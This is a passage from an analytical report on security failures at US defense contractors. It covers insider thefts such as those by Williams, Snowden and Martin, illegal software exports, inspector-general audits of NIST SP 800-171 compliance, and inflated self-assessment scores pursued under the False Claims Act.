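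The usual figure for Trenchant's loss, $35 million, is less reliable than it looks. The plea agreement lists it as an admitted loss, but it seems to have come from Williams's own estimate to the FBI, which covered only two of the eight tools. Trenchant's evidence about its losses is under seal, and Williams's lawyer complained of receiving a summary only the day before sentencing. Zero Day reported that in May 2026 the judge ordered Williams to pay the companies $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million. None of these figures includes the harm to people whose devices may have been attacked with the tools, or to the intelligence agencies that had to stop relying on them.

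Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to Operation Zero, but he kept selling. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero in February 2026, it said the firm had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to MeriTalk. The US Department of Justice said at the time of the plea that foreign hackers had "likely" used them against many victims, but it has not publicly named any.

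A week after the sentencing, researchers described an iPhone hacking kit that had spread much as officials had feared. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced its 23 exploits from a surveillance company's customer to suspected Russian spies, who used them against Ukrainians, and then to criminals in China seeking cryptocurrency. Rocky Cole of the security firm iVerify thought it "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet" that the kit was American in origin, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Nextgov mentioned Williams but did not claim that he had sold the kit, and Google said it was unclear how it had spread. The newest iPhone software the kit could attack dates from December 2023, which is consistent with the period of his thefts but also with many other possible leaks.

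It is also unclear which government security rules covered the stolen tools. His lawyer argued that they were unclassified commercial products that Trenchant could sell to anyone without the government's permission. Prosecutors said the tools were meant only for the United States and select allies, but charged him with stealing trade secrets, a crime that does not depend on classification. If the lawyer was right, the air gap may have been Trenchant's own precaution rather than a government requirement. Prosecutors accused neither Trenchant nor L3Harris of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

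Uren expected governments to respond by demanding stronger personnel security rather than doing all such work themselves. The NSA and the FBI, for instance, need different exploits and don't like sharing them, and many smaller agencies could not build their own. He also suggested that intelligence agencies are less likely than companies to leak. That may be true, but the NSA lost EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that became public in 2017. North Korean and Russian hackers then used it in two very destructive attacks.

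### Snowden and Martin at the NSA

Edward Snowden and Harold Martin both took material from the NSA while working for Booz Allen Hamilton, a large consulting and technology contractor. They worked with the agency's systems, so their cases reflect on the government's controls at least as much as on the company's.

Snowden, a system administrator in Hawaii, gave journalists a large set of files on NSA surveillance in 2013. The House Intelligence Committee said he took about 1.5 million documents, a figure his supporters dispute. He had the broad access that administrators need to keep a network running, and he could copy files to removable media. According to the committee, he began mass copying in 2012, while working for the contractor Dell. He later worked for another contractor, Booz Allen, for less than three months.

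Soon after the leak, the NSA's director announced a two-person rule that would require administrators to involve a colleague in sensitive tasks such as moving data to a portable drive. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not fully put its new protections in place. For example, it had not consistently secured its server racks or effectively cut the number of people with privileged access. The NSA was still struggling with these protections three years after the leak, so an ordinary contractor would probably find them harder to put in place.

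Martin's thefts lasted much longer, as he took classified material home for about two decades. Between 1993 and 2016 he worked on government assignments for at least seven private companies and held clearances up to some of the highest levels, according to Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Contractor Gets 9 Years for Retaining Defense Data*. FBI agents found the material in his house, car and storage shed in 2016. Prosecutors brought 20 charges in 2017 (Fortune, 2017), and he eventually pleaded guilty to keeping national defense information. The U.S. Department of Justice announced his nine-year sentence in July 2019 in *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*.

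How much Martin took is uncertain. Prosecutors first spoke of 50 terabytes, but the US attorney later said investigators had revised this "significantly downward", according to NTD. Unnamed officials told the Washington Post that the material included most of the hacking tools belonging to the NSA's elite hacking unit. Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019) reported that officials never found proof he had shared any of it. His case clearly shows that an insider could remove secrets for decades, but not that a rival obtained them.

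Booz Allen later said it had improved its hiring, according to DW. Better hiring might not have stopped Martin, who passed the government's clearance checks for over twenty years. As with Williams, the warning seems to have come from outside. Politico reported in 2019 that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky had alerted the NSA after receiving odd Twitter messages from an account that led to Martin.

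### Chenguang Gong's missile-detection files

Chenguang Gong took an engineering job at a research company in the Los Angeles area in January 2023 and lost it by the end of April. In his last month, he moved files from his work laptop to personal storage devices, about half of them after he accepted a job with a competitor. Local News Matters reported that he moved more than 3,600 files, and that investigators later found some of them on devices in his temporary home.

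The files included designs for infrared sensors. Such sensors help satellites detect nuclear missile launches and track ballistic and hypersonic missiles, and help fighter aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Gong received 46 months in prison, a $100,000 fine and an order to repay $77,408. The repayment was far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars prosecutors claimed the technology was worth, probably because the company still had its designs.

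Courthouse News' *Dual citizen faces 10 years behind bars* (2025) reported that Gong is a citizen of both the United States and China and had sought funding from Chinese government programmes. Those applications are a reason for suspicion, but according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Engineer Pleads Guilty to Stealing Trade Secret Technology*, he pleaded guilty only to theft of trade secrets, not to economic espionage for a foreign government. His method needed no skill, and employees of commercial AI firms have taken files in similar ways. Blocking his work laptop from writing to unapproved drives would have made the theft considerably harder.

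### Wen Ho Lee and the nuclear weapons codes

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist, worked on simulation codes at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1993 and 1994 he moved classified codes and data from the laboratory's secure computer system to its open one, and then to portable tapes. He made another tape in 1997. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts.

The investigation began as a search for whoever might have given China the design of the W-88 warhead, but prosecutors never charged Lee with passing anything to anyone. He spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker sentenced him to time served and apologised for how the government had treated him.

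No one disputes that Lee copied the files. He said he had wanted backups in case the laboratory's computers lost his files, and that he had thrown away the seven tapes investigators could not find. The FBI searched the local landfill for them without success. Scientists disagreed about the danger. A senior weapons official at Los Alamos testified that, in the wrong hands, the codes could change the global strategic balance, while John Richter, a veteran weapons designer, said most of the underlying science was already public.

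The secure and open parts of the computer system were supposed to be separate, but a user could transfer a file from one to the other by marking it unclassified, so the separation depended on each scientist's honesty and care. Monitoring software at Los Alamos flagged the unusually large transfers, according to a later Senate inquiry led by Arlen Specter, but nobody followed up properly. Lee's case predates modern security controls by many years, so it is weak evidence about Los Alamos today. It remains useful because the government didn't learn of the copying for about five years, even though it had its own staff at the site.

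### Exports by Pratt & Whitney Canada and RTX

Pratt & Whitney Canada, an aircraft engine maker, pleaded guilty in 2012 to illegally exporting American military software to China. The software controlled the engines on prototypes of the Z-10, China's first modern attack helicopter. The US has banned arms exports to China since 1989, and American law requires an export licence for a military aircraft's software as well as for the aircraft itself.

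The engine was a commercial model, and Pratt & Whitney Canada treated the exports as civilian. But Hamilton Sundstrand, an American sister company, had to modify the control software for the helicopter, and prosecutors considered the modified version a military item. Pratt & Whitney Canada knew from the start of the project in 2000 that the Chinese were building an attack helicopter. It did not tell Hamilton Sundstrand, whose staff believed they were working on a civilian aircraft and stopped when they found out in 2004. Pratt & Whitney Canada then modified the software itself and kept exporting it until 2005.

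The company was motivated by the prospect of a later civilian version of the helicopter, a market it thought could be worth up to $2 billion. In 2006, after an investor group began asking questions, the company and its American parent, United Technologies, disclosed the exports but made false statements about when they had known of them. The companies agreed to pay more than $75 million in total. The exports involved no theft or hacking, and the truth was kept from the people who understood the software best.

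RTX, formed by the 2020 merger of United Technologies and the missile maker Raytheon, agreed in August 2024 to a $200 million settlement with the State Department over 750 alleged violations of the export rules. Many involved data about military aircraft. The company had misjudged which parts and drawings the rules covered, so it sent some of them abroad without licences, including to China. It had also given foreign employees access to technical data without permission, which counts as an export even within the United States. Some employees had taken laptops containing controlled data to countries such as Russia, Iran and Lebanon.

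RTX reported the violations itself, and many came from Rockwell Collins, a business it had acquired. That makes the case less damning than the helicopter exports, though 750 violations at one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers suggest that its export controls were weak for years. The State Department let RTX spend half of the $200 million on improving compliance and required it to accept an outside compliance officer. The public documents do not establish that a foreign government used any of the data.

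### Foreign programmers and cloud engineers

In 2015 two contractors settled allegations that people without security clearances had worked on software for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's communications networks. The prime contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation, paid $1.35 million, and its subcontractor, NetCracker, paid $11.4 million. The government brought the case under the False Claims Act, which it also uses against contractors that misstate their cybersecurity.

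John Kingsley, a former NetCracker employee, made the allegations, which covered 2008 to 2013. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, he said that programmers in Russia had written some of the code, at about a third of the cost of cleared Americans, and that this had let viruses into Pentagon systems. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and the settlement did not establish who was right. The claim about viruses depends on the word of Kingsley, who stood to gain from the lawsuit and received about $2.4 million from it. The settlement is better evidence that a contract could require cleared staff for five years without the agency checking who was writing its software.

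Microsoft was more open about its use of foreign staff, at least on paper. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified Pentagon data. The rules barred these engineers from logging in directly, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances. An engineer in China described a task and supplied the commands, and the escort entered them into the Pentagon's system.

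Some escorts were former soldiers with little programming experience who earned not much more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that escorts had to trust the engineers because they could not tell whether the engineers' commands were harmful. Such an escort could stop a Chinese engineer from browsing files freely, but not from introducing a malicious script disguised as routine maintenance.

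Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts. The security plan it gave the Pentagon, which ProPublica later obtained, described escorts but did not mention China. Within days of the first report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work, and the Pentagon ordered a review. Nobody has publicly shown that any of the engineers stole data or planted anything. But the danger was real, because Chinese law can compel citizens and companies to help the state's intelligence services.

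### Which controls would have mattered

| Case | What failed | What would probably have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Williams | An air gap, and monitoring that never flagged his copying | A second person's approval for every copy, and an inquiry run from outside the unit |
| Snowden | Trust in administrators | Two-person approval for bulk copying |
| Martin | Clearance checks and searches at the exit | Limits on copying and printing, and more frequent searches |
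| Gong | Trust in a new employee with a work laptop | A block on personal storage devices |
| Lee | A barrier that users could cross by relabelling files | A review before any file left the secure system |
| Pratt & Whitney Canada | Export checks by managers who wanted the sale | An outside reviewer who could ask engineers and customers about the end use |
| RTX | Classification of parts, and control of laptops | Expert review of exports, and empty laptops for travel |
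| NetCracker and CSC | A clearance rule that nobody enforced | Government checks on who wrote the code, and where |
| Microsoft | Escorts who could not judge the commands | Escorts with the engineers' own level of skill |

Limits on copying are the most obvious remedy, because most of the insiders used a drive or tape that their work did not require. Such limits are easy to impose on a finance department but harder to impose on software developers, who need to test code on real devices and deliver it to customers. Trenchant could hardly have banned all transfers off its network, but it could have routed them through one machine, kept a log that the general manager could not edit, and sent that log to someone at L3Harris outside the unit.

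Two-person approval would have made Williams's method much riskier, because he would have needed to deceive or recruit a colleague each time. Its value depends heavily on who the second person is, since a subordinate may not dare to question the boss and a badly trained escort may not understand the request. Contractors also lose only 1 point in the Pentagon's scoring if they fail to separate duties.

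Neither remedy would have done much to prevent the helicopter software exports. Pratt & Whitney Canada's managers had approved them, so a second signature from the same management would have changed nothing. The engineers at Hamilton Sundstrand stopped work once they knew what the software was for, so telling them at the start might have prevented most of the exports.

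## Audits by government inspectors

Auditors can examine a company that doesn't know anything is wrong, whereas a theft becomes public only if somebody notices it. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) has audited contractors several times since 2017, and three of those audits tested enough contractors to be worth comparing. *Logical and Physical Access Controls at Missile Defense Agency Contractor Locations* (2018) covered companies working on missile defense. A 2019 audit covered contractors for agencies across the department, and *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) covered academic and research contractors.

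In each audit, the inspectors checked some of the requirements in NIST SP 800-171. They found at least one weakness at every contractor whose controls they tested. The reports identify companies only by letters, because federal law protects contractors' proprietary information.

| | 2018 audit | 2019 audit | 2022 audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen from | 631 contracts | 12,075 contractors | 15,187 contracts |
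| **Contractors tested** | **7** | **9** | **10** |
| Multifactor login not fully enforced | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Weak passwords | 4 | 7 | Counted in the row above |
| Known flaws not found, or not fixed in time | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Removable media not controlled | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Screens or accounts slow to lock | 5 | 8 | – |
| Access not matched to duties | 5 | 3 | – |
| Activity logs not produced or reviewed | 4 | 3 | – |
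| Inactive accounts left open | – | – | 4 |
| Weak physical security | – | 2 | 2 |
| No incident tracking or response plan | – | 1 | 1 |

A dash marks a control for which the inspectors published no count.

### Missile defense contractors, 2018

The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency develops the radars, interceptors and control network meant to shoot down ballistic missiles. In April 2016 its director told a House subcommittee he was worried about attackers stealing technical data from contractors' systems. Congress responded by ordering an audit. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General picked 12 contracts held by ten companies and visited seven of the companies, since the other three had no missile defense data or had finished their contracts. The office covered the government's own missile defense sites in a companion audit.

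Most of the testing took place in 2017, before the year-end deadline for meeting NIST SP 800-171, so some of the gaps were not yet breaches of contract. Three of the five companies without full multifactor login said they would have it by the deadline, and DoD OIG confirmed that one of them did. A fourth planned to have it in December 2018, a year late.

The inspectors measured patching by comparing two scans of each network, taken one or two months apart, and counting the known flaws that remained. One company had fixed all but 9 of 821 flaws. Another had left 267 of 305 unfixed, including 51 that the scanner rated critical. Both companies worked for the same agency, which checked neither, so the difference presumably came from how each company ran its network.

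The most worrying company hired an outside firm in 2008 to guard the edge of its network without agreeing on what the service included. The official who arranged this then left. When the company asked the firm what it was doing, the firm refused to answer, saying the details were proprietary. The company feared that the firm would not have to disclose a breach of its own systems, but the contract ran until April 2019. The company first scanned its servers for flaws in May 2017, six years after it began handling missile defense data. It also let staff download data for analysing algorithms onto home computers, tablets and phones without asking them to certify that the devices were secure.

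Removable media was a common problem, as in the insider cases. Five companies failed to restrict it. Two of them did encrypt what their staff copied, and one of the two said it did so to avoid spending $5,000 a year on proper controls. Encryption protects the data if an employee loses the drive, but it does not stop an employee from stealing the data.

The Missile Defense Agency had reserved the right to inspect its contractors' networks but had no process for doing so, and its deputy chief information officer said it did not have the staff. Some of its contracts also lacked the DFARS cybersecurity clause. In 2015 and 2016 the agency tried to add the clause to one company's contract. The company replied that compliance would cost the government about $10.53 million, and the agency gave up because it could not afford that.

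DoD OIG made six recommendations, including that the agency assess bidders' security before awarding contracts and fine companies that failed to protect the data. The agency's director denied that the agency contributed to the contractors' failures. He rejected three of the recommendations, including the fines, and agreed to the other three without addressing their specifics, so all six were unresolved when the report came out.

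### Contractors across the Pentagon, 2019

The Secretary of Defense asked for a wider audit on 8 June 2018, the same month the Washington Post reported the theft of submarine warfare data from a Navy contractor. The inspectors started with 48,663 open contracts and asked each contracting office which required the contractor to keep controlled unclassified information on its own network. They put the contracts in random order and drew 26 contractors, roughly one for each agency.

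Seventeen of the 26 contractors in the sample then dropped out because their contracts had expired, involved no controlled unclassified information (CUI), or kept the CUI on government systems. The information used to find contractors with CUI on their own networks was therefore wrong or out of date for about two-thirds of the sample. The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon did not know how much of its information contractors held.

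Some accounts of this audit refer to nine contractors and others to ten. Nine remained from the sample, and the inspectors added a tenth from the 2018 audit to see whether it had improved. One of the original nine worked on government equipment, so the inspectors reported only a security incident there and tested the controls of the other eight and the added company. "Nine" can therefore mean the nine left from the sample or the nine tested.

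#### What the inspectors found

At first, none of the nine tested companies required multifactor login on every workstation. Two fixed this during the audit, so the published count of companies with the problem is seven. A small contractor for the Army Corps of Engineers called the requirement a financial hardship. A contractor for Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, thought it unnecessary because its buildings were secure. Hackers logged in to QinetiQ remotely with stolen passwords, which secure buildings would not have prevented.

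The seven companies without full multifactor login were also the seven with weak passwords, so an attacker who guessed a password there might face no second check. The inspectors judged passwords and screen locks by the Pentagon's standards for its own systems, which require 15-character passwords and screens that lock after 15 idle minutes. NIST SP 800-171 sets no minimum password length or time limit for idle screens. The DoD Office of Inspector General acknowledged that contractors did not have to meet the Pentagon's standards, and the Pentagon's chief information officer refused to impose them, arguing that federal rules require a single standard for CUI. Many of the password and locking failures were therefore poor practice rather than breaches of contract.

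One company locked accounts after three wrong passwords but allowed three more tries every 25 minutes. The inspectors described this as unlimited attempts. The total number was unlimited, but the lockout held guessing to about 173 tries a day for each account, which is far too slow to crack a strong password but might eventually find a very common one.

Six of the companies missed patching deadlines that they had set themselves, which makes these failures harder to excuse. One had promised to fix serious flaws within 48 hours but left five open from August to December 2018. A Navy contractor had not installed a fix that had been available since 2011. The inspectors blacked out most of the totals, but not those for a contractor working for the office that oversees weapons testing. It had left 432 of 638 known flaws unfixed after two months, 37 of them critical and 333 high-severity. It kept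 no plan for dealing with them because, an official said, maintaining a full list would take too much effort. The Transportation Command contractor said that it had too many flaws to track. Flaws of this kind are useful to spies because the fix is public, and the Russian hackers in the 2022 warning exploited such flaws at other defense companies.

The weapons-testing contractor also failed the check on incident tracking. It reported incidents to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, as its contract required, but it told the affected users by email and kept no record of what it had done about each incident. It could easily have missed a connection between two incidents, as QinetiQ did for three years. At the time of the audit, the contractor was introducing a tracking tool.

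The Corps of Engineers contractor had the most basic problems. It did not scan for vulnerabilities, keep a visitor log or restrict physical access to its servers. Every user had the same access to the CUI. The contractor set screens to lock only after an hour because employees had complained about typing their passwords, and its administrator said the data on its removable drives was not "sensitive enough" to require encryption. The Corps' representative for the contract did not know the DFARS clause.

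Two of the nine companies had also been in the 2018 audit, so the inspectors could see what had changed. In November 2018, the company with the unexplained security provider was still using that provider without overseeing its work. It had bought a tool to record activity on its network but had set it up on only 18 of more than 200 machines because it lacked storage space. It had not finished installing multifactor login because staff had to configure 200 workstations by hand. The company that had asked for $10.53 million did much better. By February 2019 it reported multifactor login on 95% of its workstations, and it was the only one of the nine that fixed known flaws on schedule.

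#### The count of reported incidents

From March 2015 through June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents to the Cyber Crime Center, or about six a month, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. Some involved hackers gaining access and copying data, while others involved stolen laptops and phones or accidental disclosures.

The reported incidents are probably also a serious undercount. Only 126 contractors reported any, about 1% of the slightly more than 12,000 that held open contracts worth more than $1 million in June 2018. Three of the nine contractors that the inspectors tested did not properly produce or review the logs that would reveal an intruder, so they might not have detected intrusions to report. Even the contractors that reported an incident often knew little about it. In 84 cases, the contractor could not tell whether the incident had exposed personal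 information.

#### Why nobody had checked

None of the contracting offices had a process for verifying that its contractors met the requirements, and several officials believed they had no right to check. The Missile Defense Agency said it had no contractual authority over contractors' networks, and a lawyer for the Navy's information warfare command considered the company's own certification sufficient oversight. A Missile Defense Agency official believed two contractors complied fully because they had written security plans, although both had failed several of the inspectors' tests.

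This was partly a result of policy. In September 2017 the Pentagon's purchasing office told staff that the DFARS clause did not require the government to monitor compliance. One contractor told the inspectors that officials had said the Pentagon would rely on companies' own certifications. A memorandum of November 2018 encouraged on-site assessments but did not require them. Transportation Command argued that it could not start inspecting unless the companies agreed to change their contracts, which it had written on the earlier understanding.

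The DoD Office of Inspector General counted 49 recommendations in the final report. By then, management had settled four and agreed on action for another 20, leaving 25 unresolved. The Air Force objected that contracting officers are not cybersecurity experts, and the Corps of Engineers objected that monitoring a contractor's network could cost too much. Both are reasonable objections to assigning this oversight to contracting offices, but weaker objections to having anyone do it. The purchasing office agreed to the main recommendation, that the Pentagon assess compliance before awarding a contract and during the work.

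A September 2020 rule then required bidders to post a score, and DoD OIG later described the rule as a response to this audit. The inspectors had objected to relying on companies' own word, but under the new rule most companies' scores were still self-reported.

### Academic and research contractors, 2022

The next large audit ran from January to October 2021. The inspectors chose 15 research contracts, dropped five contractors that held no CUI, had finished their work or had recently been audited, and tested the remaining ten. Because of the pandemic, they inspected by video, watching administrators share their screens and asking for screenshots. This gives weaker evidence than an in-person inspection, especially for physical security, because the company has more control over what the inspectors see.

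Four of the ten contractors did not fully enforce multifactor login. One of these had it but let users log back in with only a password for 72 hours, and corrected the setting during the audit. Another said it had delayed installation to avoid contact between staff during the pandemic. All ten contractors had at least one weakness among the controls tested, but four had only one.

A project with ten users was the weakest in several respects. Its administrator had turned off the firewall's logs and alerts because there were so few users and he trusted them. He ran quick virus scans by hand, most recently 30 days before the inspectors' visit. Full scans did not fit the schedule because the computers shut down outside working hours to save money. After the visit, he turned on the alerts and set up daily full scans.

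Such quick repairs were common. Other contractors in the same audit wrote their missing repair plans, set up automatic checks for unused accounts or blocked unapproved drives soon after the inspectors raised the matter. The main obstacle in those cases was probably that nobody with authority had asked for the fixes, since it can't have been money or technical difficulty.

Control of removable media was the most common failure, found at five of the ten contractors, and also the most disputed. All five had policies on removable media but no software to enforce them. The Navy command responsible for three of the five argued that a policy could be enough, because NIST SP 800-171 says organisations "can" use technical or nontechnical controls. DoD OIG replied that a policy does not stop someone who intends to break it. The Navy had the better reading of the text, but the inspectors were right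 about the danger, since a policy would not have deterred Chenguang Gong.

Supervision had changed little since 2019. Four of the ten contracting officers had never asked for the contractor's security plan, and the Pentagon had not verified the controls at eight of the ten companies. A Navy representative responsible for four of the contractors met them only to confirm that they had policies. All ten companies had assessed themselves, and the inspectors found problems even at five whose scores were relatively high.

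The 2020 rule applied only to contracts awarded or extended after 30 November 2020, and all ten contracts were older. DoD OIG urged the purchasing office to have older contracts checked too. The office refused, citing the cost of new rules and negotiations, and added that all ten companies had now posted their scores. The inspectors replied that contracting officers already had the authority to order a government assessment without a new rule.

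### How far the counts can be generalised

The counts in the table are not reliable failure rates for the industry, because the samples of seven, nine and ten contractors are very small and the inspectors did not design them to represent all contractors. In 2019, for example, the inspectors drew roughly one company per agency, which gave a tiny agency as much weight as the Army. They also added one company for a follow-up because it had done badly before.

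Even a random sample of this size would leave wide uncertainty about the true failure rate. At 95% confidence, four failures in ten are consistent with a true rate of 12% to 74%, and seven in nine with a rate of 40% to 97%. The audits don't show whether the apparent improvement in multifactor login between 2019 and 2022 was real, due to chance, or due to a difference between research organisations and other contractors. A real improvement is plausible, since the requirements had been in force for three more years.

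The audits are more informative about how rare full compliance was. The three audits tested about two dozen different companies and found weaknesses in all of them. If half of all contractors had been fully compliant, the chance of a random sample that size including no compliant company would be less than one in a million. The samples were not truly random, but apart from the one follow-up, there is no sign that inspectors sought out bad companies. The standard was also strict, since a company could fail over one disputed setting. It is therefore safe to say that few contractors met every requirement, but this is a much weaker claim than that most were easy to steal from.

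The inspectors looked at settings, scans and paperwork. They did not search for intruders, so a company listed in the table as missing a control may never have lost a file. They also did not try to break in, so a company that passed a check might still have been breached by a competent attacker.

The finding about supervision depends less on which companies the inspectors sampled. In 2018, 2019 and 2022, the inspectors reported that contracting offices were not checking their contractors. The officials largely agreed, explaining that they lacked the authority, the staff or any instruction to do it. Those explanations concern how whole agencies worked, so they would have been just as true with a different sample of companies.

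### Classified systems

The 2018 audit contains some of the rare public evidence about contractors' classified networks. Five of the seven missile defense companies handled classified data. The inspectors examined the classified systems at three of them because those at the other two were not running.

All three contractors had neglected known flaws. Two had never scanned their classified workstations, because the machines were not connected to the internet and the government inspected them every year. The third scanned only the machines connected to the Missile Defense Agency's classified network, and it left 483 of 1,346 flaws unfixed between June and September 2017. Its security officer called the 14 most serious ones false alarms but gave DoD OIG no evidence. Two of the three had also skipped the required risk assessments, and one of these relied on the annual inspection instead.

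Isolation makes unpatched flaws less dangerous, but the inspectors noted that a disgruntled employee could still plug in an infected device. Three systems are too few to support a general claim about the classified tier, but all three companies treated isolation or government inspection as a reason to do less security work themselves.

DCSA made those inspections under its old name, the Defense Security Service. In May 2018, GAO reported that the agency was about to try out a new approach to overseeing cleared contractors without having decided who would do what. According to a summary by the DoD Office of Inspector General, this left it unclear how the agency would determine what resources it needed. The agency also had not decided how to work with the contracting offices, intelligence agencies and companies involved.

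The tenth contractor in the 2019 audit worked for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. In November 2016 one of the contractor's employees included classified information in a monthly status report, which colleagues passed along through unclassified systems. The agency investigated and concluded that the spill was contained, but it did not check that the company had removed the information everywhere. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the information stayed on a commercial cloud service and a webmail server for almost two years. Neither the company nor the agency told DCSA, which oversees such clean-ups, until October 2018. The agency later reviewed the contracting officer's performance and saw no reason to take action.

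### What became of the recommendations

DoD OIG's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (November 2023) reviewed five audits published since 2018, which together assessed 29 contractors. It covered the three large audits and two smaller ones. One of the smaller audits, from 2020, dealt with the Pentagon's artificial intelligence data and technology and included two contractors. The other, from 2023, dealt mainly with how the Pentagon marks CUI and trains people to handle it, and included three contractors.

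Weak login controls, unfixed flaws and poorly controlled removable media each turned up in four of the five audits. The inspectors also helped the Justice Department with five fraud investigations of contractors, and all five companies were slow to find or fix flaws. Those companies were already under suspicion, so their results can't be generalized to other contractors.

The five audits produced 116 recommendations about contractors' cybersecurity weaknesses. DoD OIG reported that 24 of them, or 21%, were still open in October 2023, but this percentage is unreliable. Fourteen of the 24 come from the 2023 audit, which contributed only one recommendation to the total of 116, so DoD OIG can't have counted recommendations the same way in both figures. The list of open recommendations included none from the 2018 audit or the 2020 audit of AI data.

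Most of the recommendations about individual companies seem to have led to fixes. Those about the Pentagon's own supervision stayed open longer. Seven from the 2019 audit had been open for more than four years (1,531 days). Two of these were the password and screen-lock standards that the chief information officer had refused to impose. The purchasing office had agreed in 2019 to the other five: have contractors' compliance assessed before and during each contract, require contracting offices to validate that compliance, set up a risk-based process for verifying it, have action taken against companies that fell short, and keep an accurate record of which contractors hold CUI. An open recommendation can be partly finished, and by then the Pentagon was preparing CMMC, which would cover much of this. But nearly six years after the deadline for contractors to meet the requirements, the inspectors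 still had not received proof that the Pentagon could list the companies that had to meet them.

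## Contractors' self-assessments and the lawsuits over them

Since the end of November 2020, the Pentagon has relied mainly on security scores that contractors calculate themselves. It does not publish them, so the public evidence on their accuracy comes from surveys, a few government presentations and lawsuits. Many contractors admit they fall well short of the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. The lawsuits show that at least two companies reported scores more than 200 points too high.

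### Reported scores and government checks

CyberSheath, a consulting firm that sells compliance services to defense contractors, surveys them yearly about their self-assessment scores. The average was −25 in 2022, −12 in 2024, +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). The latest survey covered 302 companies: 184 prime contractors, 107 subcontractors and 11 that were both. Even +51 is below the 88 points that CMMC requires for a conditional pass at Level 2, so the average respondent admits to gaps that would keep it from winning a contract at that level.

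The average rose 45 points between 2024 and 2025, equivalent to fixing nine of the most heavily weighted gaps. Companies may have improved that quickly, since CMMC was approaching. But the average could also have risen because different companies answered, or because companies scored themselves more generously once contracts depended on the result.

The Defense Contract Management Agency's assessment centre checks some contractors itself. In *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, two of its officials, Henderson and Spence (2022), listed the ten requirements its assessors most often found unmet. Government-validated encryption came first, followed by multifactor login and fixing known flaws. The others were risk assessments, vulnerability scans, tests of the incident response plan, a record of how each system should be configured, and three requirements about activity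 logs.

The inspectors general had found many of the same weaknesses in a different set of companies, which makes both results more credible. But these ten failures alone can't explain the worst scores. Under the Pentagon's weights, they subtract at most 36 points in total, so a company that failed all ten and nothing else would still score at least 74. A company with a negative score must have failed many more.

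### MORSECORP's score of 104

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, makes software and hardware for the Army and Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104, six points below the maximum. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. By then the Pentagon's database had shown the wrong score for more than two years.

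The consultant found that MORSECORP was failing 78% of the requirements, or about 86 of the 110, according to The Record's *Defense contractor to pay $4.6 million over third-party provider’s security weakness*. The company had lost 252 of the 313 points it could lose, or 81%, so its failures were not mainly in the minor requirements.

When it settled in March 2025, MORSECORP also admitted that for more than four years it had used an outside email provider without making sure that the provider met the federal standard. It admitted too that until January 2021 it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. A company must have a plan before it can score itself, so MORSECORP either wrote its plans and calculated its score in that same month or broke the rule.

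Unfinished work earns almost no credit, so a company that had half-finished everything would score about −200. A score of −142 therefore does not mean that a company has almost no security. Some of the 246-point gap may have come from counting partial work as complete. That could explain the original error, but it does not explain why the score went uncorrected for eleven months after the consultant's warning.

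The government learned of the problem from MORSECORP's head of security, who filed a lawsuit in January 2023 alleging that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. The complaint said the company had used false statements about its security to win contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The Justice Department did not allege that anyone had stolen data.

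### How the False Claims Act works

The lawsuit relied on the False Claims Act, an 1863 law against defrauding the government. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, but not an honest mistake. In a cybersecurity case, the alleged fraud is billing for work under a contract while knowing that the required security is missing, so prosecutors don't need to show that a hacker got in.

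A private person can sue on the government's behalf. The complaint stays sealed while the government investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If the case succeeds, the whistleblower receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, according to *Our Successes*, a page by Whistleblower Law Collaborative, the firm that represented MORSECORP's head of security. That whistleblower received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement.

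In 2021 the Justice Department began an initiative to take legal action against contractors with poor cybersecurity. The settlement with MORSECORP was the initiative's ninth, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). It was the first based on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly, according to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE*.

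Companies usually settle without admitting liability, and MORSECORP was unusual in accepting a list of facts. Most of the rows below therefore describe allegations by the government or a whistleblower, not court findings.

| Company and year of settlement | Alleged conduct | Paid | Who brought the problem to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | Misrepresented its security in Pentagon and NASA contracts | $9 million | A former senior cybersecurity manager |
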